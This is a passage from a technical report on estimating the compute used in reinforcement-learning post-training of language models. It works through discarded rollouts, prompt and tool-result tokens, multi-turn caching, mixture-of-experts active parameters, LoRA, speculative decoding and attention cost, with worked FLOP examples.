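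### Other gaps between generated and trained tokens

In asynchronous training, the policy generates new rollouts while the update on earlier ones is still running, so a long rollout may begin under one version of the policy and end under another. The software behind *INTELLECT-3* discards a rollout if more than eight versions contributed to it. With steps of 1,500 seconds, a rollout would have to run for about three hours to be discarded, and even a response of maximum length finishes sooner if the chips produce more than about six tokens per second for it. Discarded rollouts are therefore probably a small loss in single-answer tasks, though slow tools could make them more common. Rollouts still unfinished when the run ends are also a small loss. *Magistral* keeps at most two batches' worth in progress at a time, which is negligible over hundreds of iterations.

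The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists three methods, GFPO, PODS and CPPO, that train on only part of each group of answers. If a recipe generates 16 answers per prompt and trains on four, the update processes roughly a quarter of the generated tokens, or somewhat less if the selection favours short answers. The survey also describes SRPO, which drops groups with only correct answers but keeps those with only wrong ones, since the policy may learn to solve those prompts later.

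In other recipes, G varies. One of the methods in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, normally generates eight answers per prompt. If the policy got every answer to a prompt right on the previous visit, the prompt counts as solved and gets only two. The saved attempts go to the other prompts, up to a limit of 16 answers each. With 32 prompts in a batch, the total stays at 256 rollouts as long as fewer than 19 prompts are solved. With 19 or more solved, the other prompts all reach their limit and the total falls, to 64 if every prompt is solved. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) generates answers in stages and stops once one is correct, so easy prompts use fewer rollouts than hard ones. If every answer is wrong, the method may replace one of them with a correct answer stored from an earlier step,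 in which case the update processes text that the policy did not generate in that iteration.

Evaluation and filtering produce rollouts that never enter an update. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each. A standard run generates 76,800 training rollouts over the same 100 steps, so the tests add 21% to generation. If test answers are about as long as training ones, that adds about 5% to total compute at a multiplier of 8. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* describes generating eight answers to each candidate prompt before the run to remove the easy ones. Nearly 105,000 prompts remained in the final set, which implies roughly 840,000 or more preliminary rollouts, compared with 717,000 in the training batches. But each preliminary token takes only 2N FLOPs, and whether to count this work depends on how the training total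 is defined.

### The formula with a discard fraction

Let d be the fraction of generated tokens that never reach the update. Then

trained tokens = (1 − d) × generated tokens

and, if the optional forward passes run only on the rollouts that remain,

C ≈ N × [2 × generated tokens + (multiplier − 2) × trained tokens]

To apply this, a reader has to know whether the declared batch is the one before or after discarding. Consider an 8-billion-parameter model with a multiplier of 8, 1,000 iterations and a mean response of 5,000 tokens. Each iteration generates 1,280 rollouts and keeps 768 of them, so d is 0.4 if kept and discarded rollouts are equally long. The policy generates 6.4 × 10⁹ tokens and trains on 3.84 × 10⁹:

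(8 × 10⁹) × [2 × (6.4 × 10⁹) + 6 × (3.84 × 10⁹)] ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Suppose a run generates a batch of 1,280 rollouts and trains on 768 of them, but the recipe gives only one of these numbers. Applying 8N per token to all 1,280 gives 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 43% too high. Applying it to 768 gives 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 14% too low. The error grows with d. With DAPO's threefold oversampling, generation takes 6N per trained token instead of 2N, so the total rises from 8N to 12N.

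The 1.1 × 10¹⁰ tokens calculated above for the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* are trained tokens, because the system refills its batches. The table of settings doesn't list the share of generated tokens that was discarded. If none were discarded, the policy generated 1.1 × 10¹⁰ tokens, and if two-thirds were, it generated 3.4 × 10¹⁰. At a base multiplier of 8, discarding two-thirds would raise the compute needed by 50%.

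Answers in discarded groups may also differ in length from the rest. Hard problems often produce long answers, so a run that discards many all-wrong groups can lose a larger share of its tokens than of its rollouts. Declaring the two token totals is therefore better than declaring d.

### When prompt tokens matter

The count so far covers only responses, but the policy also processes the prompt, with a forward pass during generation and forward and backward passes during training. Although prompt tokens earn no reward of their own, they need the backward pass because the response depends on their activations, and gradients flow back through them.

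All G rollouts in a group start from the same prompt of P tokens. Generation software can process the prompt once, store the results and share them among the rollouts, which reduces that part of the compute from 2N × G × P to 2N × P. Training software typically attaches a copy of the prompt to every response, so the remaining passes still process it G times. In units of N, a group then costs

multiplier × G × L + 2P + (multiplier − 2) × G × P

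With eight rollouts and a multiplier of 8, a 200-token mathematics prompt adds only about 1% to the compute for 15,000-token responses and can be ignored. The prompt matters much more if the policy reads a 2,000-token document and writes a 500-token summary. With the same settings, and the prompt shared during generation, the responses use 32,000 units and the prompt uses 100,000, so counting only response tokens would leave out three-quarters of the compute. Without sharing, the prompt would use 128,000 units. If the training software also processed the prompt only once per group, it would use 16,000.

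### How far the number of rollouts per prompt can be guessed

If a developer declares the number of prompts but not G, an outsider might guess G by assuming that the developer chose the most efficient value. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for that value in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They define sampling compute as prompts per batch × rollouts per prompt × iterations, which is the formula above without L. They count rollouts instead of tokens because nobody can reliably estimate token counts before a run.

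The main experiments compared values of G, the number of rollouts per prompt, from 8 to 2,048 by their validation scores at each budget. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups started slowly but kept improving, so the best G rose with the budget up to a point. With 32 prompts per batch on the easier problems, groups larger than 512 brought no further gain, even at the highest budgets. On hard problems the best G levelled off earlier, because many of the rollouts in very large groups go to prompts the policy cannot solve at all.

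The level at which the best G stops rising also depends on the model and the data. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it stopped rising at 256. For the two other models, validation scores on easy problems had already levelled off or begun to fall at 128. With 1,024 prompts per batch, the best G was as low as 16 in some experiments. This may reflect Cheng and colleagues' cap on total batch size, which limited G to 16 for hard problems.

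The analysis shows the same pattern in tokens as in rollouts, because the two units differ by a nearly constant factor, the mean response length. Runs with the largest budgets tended to have longer responses, so converting rollouts into tokens with a length measured in a small trial will tend to underestimate the number of tokens in a large run.

Actual recipes vary too much from the optimum for it to be a useful guide. The main runs in *Olmo 3* used 8 rollouts per prompt, those in *INTELLECT-3* and ScaleRL used 16, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Developers may have little reason to search for the best value within this range. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt with the total batch fixed, and found almost no difference in how performance grew with compute. Even among published recipes, a guess at G could be wrong by a factor of eight, which would make an estimate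 based on the number of prompts wrong by the same factor.

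## How do tool use and multi-turn tasks change the count?

In many recent runs, the policy learns to act as an agent, working on a task over many turns with tools such as a command line or a web browser. It reads the task, then writes some reasoning and a tool call. A program outside the model runs the call and appends the result to the text. The policy reads the result, writes its next call, and continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.

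"Turn" has no fixed meaning. In LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an explanation of how open-source training software handles multi-turn rollouts, a turn is one call to the model. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, counts each exchange between user and agent as a turn, and an exchange may include several model messages. If a recipe gives 20 turns per rollout, the number of model calls could be 20 or much higher. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by declaring the number of model calls.

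### Written tokens and read tokens

The policy writes only part of an agentic rollout and reads the rest, which consists of the task and the tool results. Training normally leaves the read tokens out of the loss, the quantity that the update is meant to reduce, because the policy did not generate them. For example, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on software repair and command-line tasks in *ThunderSync* and computed the loss on written tokens alone.

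Read tokens still take as much compute as written ones. During generation, the policy needs a forward pass over a tool result before it can respond to it, which takes 2N per token. In the update, read tokens go through both the forward and the backward pass, as prompt tokens do. The token formula for single answers therefore needs a longer L:

C ≈ multiplier × N × (number of rollouts) × (written + read tokens per rollout)

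Tokens that the policy reads can make up most of the total. Kang and colleagues limited each rollout to 131,072 tokens, of which the policy could write at most 16,384. In a rollout that reached both limits, the policy would read seven-eighths of the tokens, so counting only written tokens would understate the total by a factor of eight. Their model has 27 billion parameters, and each update uses 256 rollouts and no reference model. At a multiplier of 8, an update could take up to 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 0.9 × 10¹⁸ for the written tokens.

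The tightest training limit sets the maximum token count. Kang and colleagues also allowed 300 turns and 4,096 tokens per tool result. Multiplying these gives 1.2 million tokens, more than nine times the context limit, so the product is not a useful maximum. Evaluation limits can be looser than training limits. The software agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) had 60 turns and 65,536 tokens of context in training, but 150 turns and 131,072 tokens in evaluation.

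### Caching earlier text

Generation software can cache the keys and values of earlier tokens between turns, so that the policy processes only the new text when a tool result arrives. Without this cache, the policy must reprocess the whole history at every turn.

Take a rollout of 20 turns. At each turn the policy reads 1,500 new tokens (first the task, then tool results) and writes 500, so the finished rollout has 40,000 tokens, including 10,000 written ones. With a cache, generation takes one forward pass over 40,000 tokens. Without one, the policy processes 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to 40,000:

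2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens

This is 10.5 times as many. For T turns of equal length the factor is (T + 1) / 2, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In a smaller example from *KV Cache Management*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library PSRL, ten turns of 1,000 tokens require processing about 55,000 tokens without a cache and 10,000 with one.

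A cache may not help on every turn. Large runs spread generation over several copies of the model, and Fireworks' *rollout inference*, a guide from a company that hosts models, advises developers to send all turns of a rollout to the same copy because the cache is stored there. Updating the parameters also makes the old keys and values invalid. Kang and colleagues clear the cache after each update, which adds no computation in synchronous training because no rollout is in progress at that point. In asynchronous training, the policy would then have to reprocess the history of every unfinished rollout.

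The recipe should declare the cache hit rate, the share of earlier tokens that the software finds in the cache. In the 20-turn example, the history adds up to 380,000 repeated tokens. At a 90% hit rate, the policy still has to process 38,000 of them again, which adds 76,000N to a total of 320,000N, increasing it by 24%.

### When each turn becomes a training example

After generation, the software can pass the whole rollout through the update as one sequence, or it can make each turn a separate training example that includes the full history before it. In the 20-turn example, using separate examples puts 420,000 tokens through the update instead of 40,000. The table combines both choices for a run without a reference model or an old-policy pass.

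| Cache across turns | Training examples | Generation | Update | Total | Total for 8 billion parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | one per rollout | 80,000N | 240,000N | 320,000N | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| no | one per rollout | 840,000N | 240,000N | 1,080,000N | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| yes | one per turn | 80,000N | 2,520,000N | 2,600,000N | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| no | one per turn | 840,000N | 2,520,000N | 3,360,000N | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

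Training on each turn as a separate example adds more compute than generating without a cache, because the update takes three times as much compute per token as generation. LMSYS estimates that a typical software task has 30 to 50 turns and that training on it as a single sequence saves an order of magnitude. For that many turns of equal length, the formula gives a factor of 15 to 26 for the update.

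A developer may end up with separate examples without intending to. The software can join two turns only if the second prompt repeats all the earlier text exactly and adds to the end. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension*, part of a training service's documentation, calls this the extension property. It often fails because the chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model, deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Prime Intellect's documentation lists the Qwen3, GLM and MiniMax templates among those that do this. According to LMSYS, an extra space after a comma in a tool call also breaks the match. Prime Intellect's software joins turns where it can and starts a new example wherever the text stops matching. Two runs with the same batch size and rollout length can therefore differ severalfold in compute because of their templates.

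Deleting old reasoning shortens the context but does not make up for this. If 400 of the 500 tokens written at each turn are reasoning, and the template deletes them as soon as the next turn begins, the 20 examples contain 344,000 tokens, still 8.6 times the original 40,000. Thinking Machines suggests deleting reasoning only every few turns. Deleting it once, after turn 10, would turn the rollout into two examples of 20,000 and 36,000 tokens, or 56,000 in total.

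Some software keeps separate examples but avoids the repeated work. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models with 9.8 billion active parameters, describes a system that treats each turn as its own example, then merges examples with the same beginning into a tree and computes the shared part once. The result is mathematically the same, and training runs up to 40 times faster. *Tree Training* (2025) reports a speedup of up to 6.2 times from the same idea. For fine-tuning on conversations with deleted reasoning, Goru, Mehta and Jain, in *One-Pass to Reason*, duplicate the response tokens and restrict which tokens can attend to which, so that one pass covers all the turns.

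The number of training examples per rollout would therefore show how rollouts were split, but not whether the software later merged the examples. The number of tokens that pass through the update after any merging is a better figure to declare. If it is close to the total length of the rollouts, little text went through twice.

### Summarising long histories

Rollouts on long tasks can exceed the context limit. *ECHO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools over many turns, splits these rollouts into segments and starts each new one from a shortened version of the earlier text. Either a fixed rule or the policy determines when a new segment starts.

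Suppose the policy in the 20-turn example writes a 1,000-token summary after turn 10 and continues with only the task and the summary. The first segment has 21,000 tokens. The second starts with 2,500 and adds 20,000, so the total is 43,500, or 9% more than without the summary. The longest context falls from 40,000 tokens to 22,500, which reduces the attention term but not the 2N and 4N terms for each token.

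A bigger risk is that an outsider treats the context limit as the maximum length of a rollout. With a limit of 25,000 tokens, the rollout above would exceed it by 74%. Summaries can also make rollouts longer, because they let the policy continue where it would otherwise have to stop. *ECHO* reports that summarising leads to more turns and longer responses.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the question, the initial plan and the last few turns of reasoning at each segment boundary, and drop all the raw tool results. Training a research agent this way was about twice as fast as training on full rollouts of 128,000 tokens, with nearly the same performance. Generating text with a long context is slow even when it involves little arithmetic, so the speedup does not show that the arithmetic halved. Reporting the number of segments per rollout would make this kind of training visible, and multiplying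 that number by the mean segment length gives the tokens per rollout.

### Sub-agents and parallel calls

An agent can also hand parts of a task to other agents. Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes a system for the Kimi models in which an orchestrator assigns work to sub-agents, each with its own context, and combines their results. The sub-agents work in parallel, so answers arrive up to 4.5 times faster, but the total compute is still the sum over all the agents.

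If the main agent in the 20-turn example also starts four sub-agents that process 20,000 tokens each, the task takes 120,000 tokens, three times the main agent's own 40,000. At 8N per token, the total rises from 320,000N to 960,000N. If training updates only the main agent's behaviour, the sub-agents' tokens take 2N each and the total is 480,000N. Prime Intellect's software puts each agent's turns into separate training examples, and the main agent receives only the sub-agent's final result. A mean length calculated from the main agent's text would therefore omit the rest of the sub-agents' tokens.

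The number of sub-agents may also change during a run. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a reward for finishing a task quickly, which encourages the policy to work in parallel. A developer therefore has to declare the mean number of sub-agents per rollout over the whole run, how many tokens they process, and whether those tokens are used in the update.

The same problem can occur without sub-agents. In *PI-Mem* (2026), a method for reasoning over very long documents, one rollout consists of separate model calls that read parts of the document, merge the notes and write the final answer. The reward depends on the final answer and the number of turns, but training uses the text from every call. The length of the final answer is therefore a poor basis for estimating the compute. If the recipe gave the number of calls per rollout, a reader would know to count the text from the other calls too.

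### How published agentic runs report compute

Turn counts and lengths vary widely between published runs:

| Source | Turns per rollout in training | Token limits in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Planner-R1* | up to 30 | 8,192 per tool result, 30,500 per response |
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | up to 60 | 65,536 of context |
| Kang and colleagues | up to 300 | 16,384 written, 131,072 of context |

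*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) covers much shorter tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained to use websites, first by imitating a 70-billion-parameter teacher and then with GRPO. Good policies needed 2 to 5 steps on the simpler tasks and 3 to 10 on the harder ones, with a context of about 16,000 tokens. But each step has its own prompt, and on the harder tasks the description of a web page can fill most of that prompt. The model could therefore process up to 160,000 tokens in a ten-step rollout, nearly all of them input.

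On the simpler tasks, the combined training matched the best result of imitation alone with about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 11 × 10¹⁸. Both totals include the compute the teacher used to generate examples, even the failed attempts that the researchers discarded. The researchers calculated the FLOP per token from the model's dimensions and multiplied it by the number of tokens.

The printed formula seems to count the backward pass twice. For example, it gives the feed-forward layers as

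18 × (layers) × (width) × (feed-forward width)

Each feed-forward layer in a Llama model has three matrices. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a forward pass takes 6 × (width) × (feed-forward width) per token, so the formula's coefficient of 18 already covers a forward and a backward pass. For training tokens, the formula then multiplies by another 1 + 3, which gives about 24N per token plus attention. Applying the same factor of 4 to a forward pass of 2N would give 8N, the correct count for generation and one update.

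If the published totals follow the printed formula, they are about three times too high, and the corrected figures are roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ and 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 45% saving hardly changes, because the factor of three applies to every stage. A smaller error remains in the imitation stage, where the student's tokens would still count at 8N after the correction although they need only 6N.

The update-only totals in *Planner-R1* do include read tokens, because the counter in its training software covers every token in the update.

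Other agentic reports give chip time or cost. Kang and colleagues compare their methods in GPU-hours, with a main budget of 128 GPU-hours. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal and other professional work. Chen, Parker and colleagues report that the final training run of their larger model took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in GPU costs, and that they never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. At the peak rate that Kang and colleagues use for this chip, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 368 chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks. The real total must be well below this, and it includes training other than reinforcement learning.

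Chip time gives an especially imprecise estimate of compute for agentic runs because chips often sit idle until the slowest rollouts and their tests finish. In Kang and colleagues' synchronous runs, the chips that computed the updates were idle for 49.5% of each step. Applying their utilisation during updates to the whole step would roughly double the compute estimate for those chips.

### Work outside the model

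None of these FLOP formulas counts the computation done by the tools themselves. The web agents in Vattikonda and colleagues' study used real browsers, and Kang and colleagues' agents ran commands and software tests. This work runs mostly on ordinary processors, and omitting it changes the total little. A processor core that performs 10¹¹ operations per second could do at most 1.2 × 10¹³ operations in 120 seconds, the usual time limit for a command in Kang and colleagues' set-up. This is about 0.5% of the 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the 20-turn rollout with an 8-billion-parameter model. Even if all 19 tool calls ran to the limit, they would add less than 10%.

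The omission matters more if a tool runs a large neural network, for instance to simulate a user, or if the task itself is to train a model. Some tasks in Terminal Bench 4.0, which Kang and colleagues used for evaluation, require their own GPUs. A recipe for training on tasks like these would have to list that computation separately, as it would for a model that judges long reports.

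## How do mixture-of-experts models and long responses change the cost per token?

The formulas so far assume that a forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token, regardless of the token's position in the text. To apply them, an outsider has to know which of a model's parameters to count in N. For long responses, the attention term, which the formulas omit, can also exceed 2N.

### Which parameters to count

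Most layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers with 256 experts each. Eight of these process any given token, along with one shared expert that every token uses. Epoch AI works out the size of the experts from the model's configuration. Each has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44 million parameters, so the experts that the router chooses from hold

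58 × 256 × 44 million ≈ 650 billion

of the 671 billion parameters. The nine experts that process a token hold only 23 billion across all layers. The attention matrices add about 11 billion, and three ordinary layers and the vocabulary tables bring the active total to 37 billion.

Later models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025) covers a reasoning model from another Chinese developer.

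| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Error from using the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 10 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 times |

The router sends every token to the same number of experts, so N does not depend on which experts it picks. The generation software and the training software can pick different experts for the same text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a fix in which the update reuses the experts that processed each token during generation. This makes training more stable without changing the FLOP count.

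Published parameter counts usually include the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, so N should exclude this table. The output layer, which scores every possible next token, is often a separate table of the same size, but it does a full matrix multiplication, so N should include it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a common base model for reinforcement learning experiments, each table has about 0.54 billion of the 7.6 billion parameters, so counting both makes N about 8% too high. The error is smaller in large models.

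One recent model has two values of N. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for most tokens it reads. Its upper 20 layers take their information about earlier text from the output of the lower 20, so most of the input can skip the upper half. In the 20-turn rollout from the previous section, the policy read 30,000 tokens and wrote 10,000. Generation would take

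2 × (8 × 10⁹ × 30,000 + 16 × 10⁹ × 10,000) = 8.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

and using 16 billion for every token would overstate this by 60%. In the update, the written tokens need all 16 billion. The read tokens might skip the upper layers there too, but only if the training software supports it.

### LoRA

Some developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a typical rank of 32, the pair has 1.6% as many parameters as the original.

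LoRA does not reduce compute in proportion to the number of trained parameters, because every token still passes through the whole model. Generation and the forward pass of the update still take 2N FLOPs per token each. The backward pass can skip the parameter gradients of the frozen matrices, but it still has to compute the input gradients, because the trained matrices in earlier layers get their gradients through them. The backward pass therefore takes about 2N instead of 4N, and the basic multiplier falls from 8 to about 6.

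If a recipe gives only the number of trainable parameters, the compute estimate can be far too low. In the example, counting 8 FLOP per token for each trainable parameter gives 0.125N, while the real figure is about 6.1N, nearly 50 times as much. A penalty for drifting from the starting model still adds 2N. Using the frozen matrices as the reference model saves memory, but the software has to run them over every rollout.

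### Speculative decoding

To speed up generation, some developers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next K tokens and the policy checks them all in a single forward pass. As *Accelerate Speculative Decoding with Sparse Computation in Verification* (2025) explains, the policy accepts or rejects the proposals in order and discards every proposal after the first rejection. The policy also generates one token itself in each pass. The acceptance rule preserves the policy's output distribution, so the number of trained tokens does not change.

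The rejected tokens still take compute. A pass covers K + 1 positions, and *Exstill* (2026) defines the accepted length as the average number of tokens that each pass yields, including the policy's own. Generation therefore takes

2N × (K + 1) / (accepted length)

per token kept, plus the draft model's compute. With seven proposals per pass and an accepted length of 4.4, the figure is 3.6N instead of 2N. This raises a multiplier of 8 to 9.6, even though generation finishes sooner.

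Guo and colleagues used speculative decoding to generate DeepSeek-R1's rollouts, with a small extra component of the policy as the draft model. If a draft model like this proposes one token at a time and the policy accepts 80% of the proposals, each pass of the policy processes two positions and yields 1.8 tokens on average. Generation then takes 11% more compute per token, which adds only 3% to a total of 8N per token.

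*SPEC-RL* (2025) uses the policy's earlier answers to the same prompts as drafts. Suppose the policy checks an old answer of 5,000 tokens, accepts the first 3,000 and writes 2,000 new ones. This puts 7,000 tokens through a forward pass, compared with 5,000 if the policy wrote the answer from scratch, so the arithmetic for generation rises by 40%. An estimate that counted only newly written tokens would wrongly show a 60% fall.

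### The attention term in a dense model

For attention, every layer compares the new token's query, a list of numbers, with the keys of all earlier tokens, and then forms a weighted sum of their values. It does this in several parallel copies called heads. The attention width is the number of heads times the length of each head's list. With t earlier tokens, the comparison and the weighted sum each take 2 × (attention width) × t FLOP per layer, so a forward pass needs an extra

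4 × (layers) × (attention width) × t

for this token. In a sequence of S tokens, the average token has about S / 2 tokens before it. The average addition is 2 × (layers) × (attention width) × S, and dividing by 2N gives

attention ratio = (layers) × (attention width) × S / N

In a standard dense model, the attention width equals the model's width and N is about 12 × (layers) × (width)², so the ratio is S / (12 × width), as in the formula from Kaplan and colleagues. The backward pass takes twice as much attention compute as the forward pass, just as it does for the parameters. The ratio therefore raises the whole multiplier by the same proportion. (LoRA saves nothing here, because attention has no parameters of its own to freeze.)

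The table assumes a small model with a width of 4,096, typical of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a large one with a width of 8,192, typical of models with 70 billion.

| Sequence length | Small model: attention adds | 8N becomes | Large model: attention adds | 8N becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8% | 8.7N | 4% | 8.3N |
| 32,000 | 65% | 13.2N | 33% | 10.6N |
| 128,000 | 260% | 28.8N | 130% | 18.4N |

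Attention takes as much compute as the parameters do for a token with about 6 × width tokens before it. That is 49,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B, which has a width of 8,192, and Epoch AI gives about 50,000. Averaged over a whole response, the two are equal only at twice that length, because the early tokens have little text before them. Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads, which saves memory but not arithmetic, because each head still computes its own attention scores.

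### Why the mean length is not enough

Each token needs the same amount of parameter compute, so the mean response length is enough to calculate that part of the total. The attention compute for a whole response grows with S², so the total for a run depends on the mean of the squared lengths. That mean is never smaller than the square of the mean length, and it can be much larger if lengths vary widely.

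*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts mathematics problems by difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 2,253 tokens for the easy set and 8,532 for the hard set. In an equal mix of the two, the mean length is about 5,400 tokens. The mean of the squared lengths is at least 34% larger than the square of the mean length, even if all solutions within each set are equally long.

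To correct the ratio, replace S with an effective length:

effective length = (mean of squared lengths) / (mean length)

In the mixed set, the effective length is at least 7,200 tokens. If a recipe gives only the mean and the maximum, the effective length is between them. The 32-billion-parameter run in *Olmo 3* had a mean of 14,628 tokens and a maximum of 32,768. At those lengths, attention in a dense model of width 4,096 would add between 30% and 67% to the compute per token. Responses that grow longer during the run also widen the spread. The effect is small for steady growth from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, where the mean square is 8% larger than the square of the mean.

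Splitting a long rollout has the opposite effect. In the 20-turn rollout with a summary halfway, replacing one sequence of 40,000 tokens with segments of 21,000 and 22,500 tokens reduces the sum of the squared lengths, and therefore the attention compute, by 41%.

### A check against published totals

Ding and colleagues estimate compute with a formula from the training library verl. The formula counts the parameters of each layer and both vocabulary tables, and adds 4 × S × (layers) × (width) per token for attention, where S is the average sequence length. This attention term is twice the average derived above because it treats every token as if S tokens came before it.

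Their totals for supervised fine-tuning can be used to test the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the hard problems for 360 steps, with 512 sequences per step and an average of 8,633 tokens per sequence including the prompt, for a total of 1.59 × 10⁹ tokens. For this model, which has 28 layers and a width of 3,584, their formula gives 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, matching the published figure. Leaving out the embedding table and counting attention only to earlier tokens gives 7.6 × 10¹⁹. The published total is 18% higher, with about 7 percentage points from the embedding table and 11 from attention.

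Some software computes attention for every pair of tokens and then discards the half that refers to later tokens. With such software, the larger attention figure would be right for the update, but not for generation, when the later tokens do not exist yet. The formula also uses the mean length, which makes its attention term too low. The two errors cancel when the effective length is exactly twice the mean.

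For reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues count one forward pass for generation and the equivalent of three for the update, for a total of 8N plus attention. They also count the rollouts that DAPO generates and discards. The formula is a good basis for estimating compute in dense models, but it does not fit models with other kinds of attention.

### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V3

For a 4,000-token response in DeepSeek-V3, attention compute is 14% of the parameter compute in training and 46% in generation, as derived below. The dense formula would put it at only 5%. That formula seems to apply because the model's 37 billion active parameters happen to be almost exactly 12 × (layers) × (width)².

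The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the necessary dimensions. The model has 61 layers and 128 heads. Each head compares lists of 192 numbers, 128 for content and 64 for position, and sums values of 128 numbers. Storing all of these for every earlier token would take

128 × (192 + 128) = 40,960 numbers per token and layer

The model instead stores a 512-number compressed version, shared by all heads, plus 64 numbers for position. This reduces the memory needed by a factor of 71.

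According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an updated version of the model expands the keys and values during training and when it reads a prompt, but works directly on the compressed version when it generates. In training, all the tokens are available at once, so the software can expand each token's keys and values once and use them for every later token. The matrices that do this are already part of N. In generation, the software would have to expand the whole history again for each new token, or else store the expanded version and lose the memory saving. It therefore converts the new token's queries to the compressed form and compares those. But each of the 128 heads then has to process 576 numbers instead of 192 in the comparison, and 512 instead of 128 in the weighted sum. Per earlier token and layer, this takes

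- generation: 2 × 128 × (576 + 512) ≈ 279,000 FLOP
- training: 2 × 128 × (192 + 128) ≈ 82,000 FLOP

Generation therefore takes 3.4 times as much attention compute as a forward pass in training. Across all 61 layers, generating one token takes 17 million FLOP of attention compute for each earlier token, plus 74 billion FLOP for the parameters. Attention and parameter compute are equal at about 4,400 earlier tokens, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 5,000. In training, they are equal at about 14,800.

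| Response length | Attention added in generation | Attention added in training | 8N becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 46% | 14% | 9.7N |
| 32,000 | 367% | 108% | 21.8N |
| 128,000 | 1,469% | 432% | 63.3N |

Generation takes a quarter of the compute in an 8N run if attention is ignored, and half at 128,000 tokens if attention is counted. Attention therefore increases generation compute by a larger factor than training compute, so this model needs a separate correction factor for each. Any optional forward pass should use the training factor.

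Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training doubled the compute for generation from 2 to 4 FLOP per parameter per token, based on a mean response of about 4,000 tokens. The average token in a response of that length has 2,000 tokens before it, so the derivation above gives 2.9. Reaching 4 would require an effective length of about 8,700 tokens. This is possible if the run had many short responses and some very long ones, but the mean alone is not enough to establish that.

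### Sparse attention

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same basic design, but its main attention uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each token. A small component called the indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the highest-scoring ones are used. The main attention's compute per token stops growing once the text is longer than 2,048 tokens, but the indexer's keeps growing because it has to score the entire preceding text for each token, as *ADIndex* (2026) points out.

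The main attention works on the compressed version, so it takes up to 35 billion FLOP per token, or 47% of the parameter compute. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 64 heads of 128 numbers for the indexer in the later models. If the indexer here has the same dimensions, it takes about 16,000 FLOP per earlier token in each layer, compared with 279,000 for the main attention. Over a response of 128,000 tokens, the indexer would then add an average of 86% of the parameter compute, more than the main attention adds.

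*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that post-training also used sparse attention. Training and generation therefore use similar amounts of attention compute per forward pass. For 32,000-token responses, a multiplier of 8 rises to roughly 13, compared with 21.8 for DeepSeek-V3. Short prompts are an exception, because the model processes them faster with expanded keys and values.

DeepSeek-V4 also shortens the list that the indexer searches. In some layers, it merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer picks 512 entries in the Flash version or 1,024 in Pro. In other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Every layer also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed. In the Flash version, 21 layers use the indexer and 20 use the heavier compression, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), and the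 first two layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. With these settings, attention adds just 34% for a 128,000-token response.

We can check this way of counting against a published comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of one million tokens, Pro needs 27% of DeepSeek-V3.2's FLOP per token and Flash 10%. Counting operations from the settings gives 27% and 12%. The published figures are in 8-bit equivalents, where a 4-bit operation counts as half and a 16-bit operation as two. With those weights, and assuming that the main attention uses 16-bit numbers, we get 27% and 10%.

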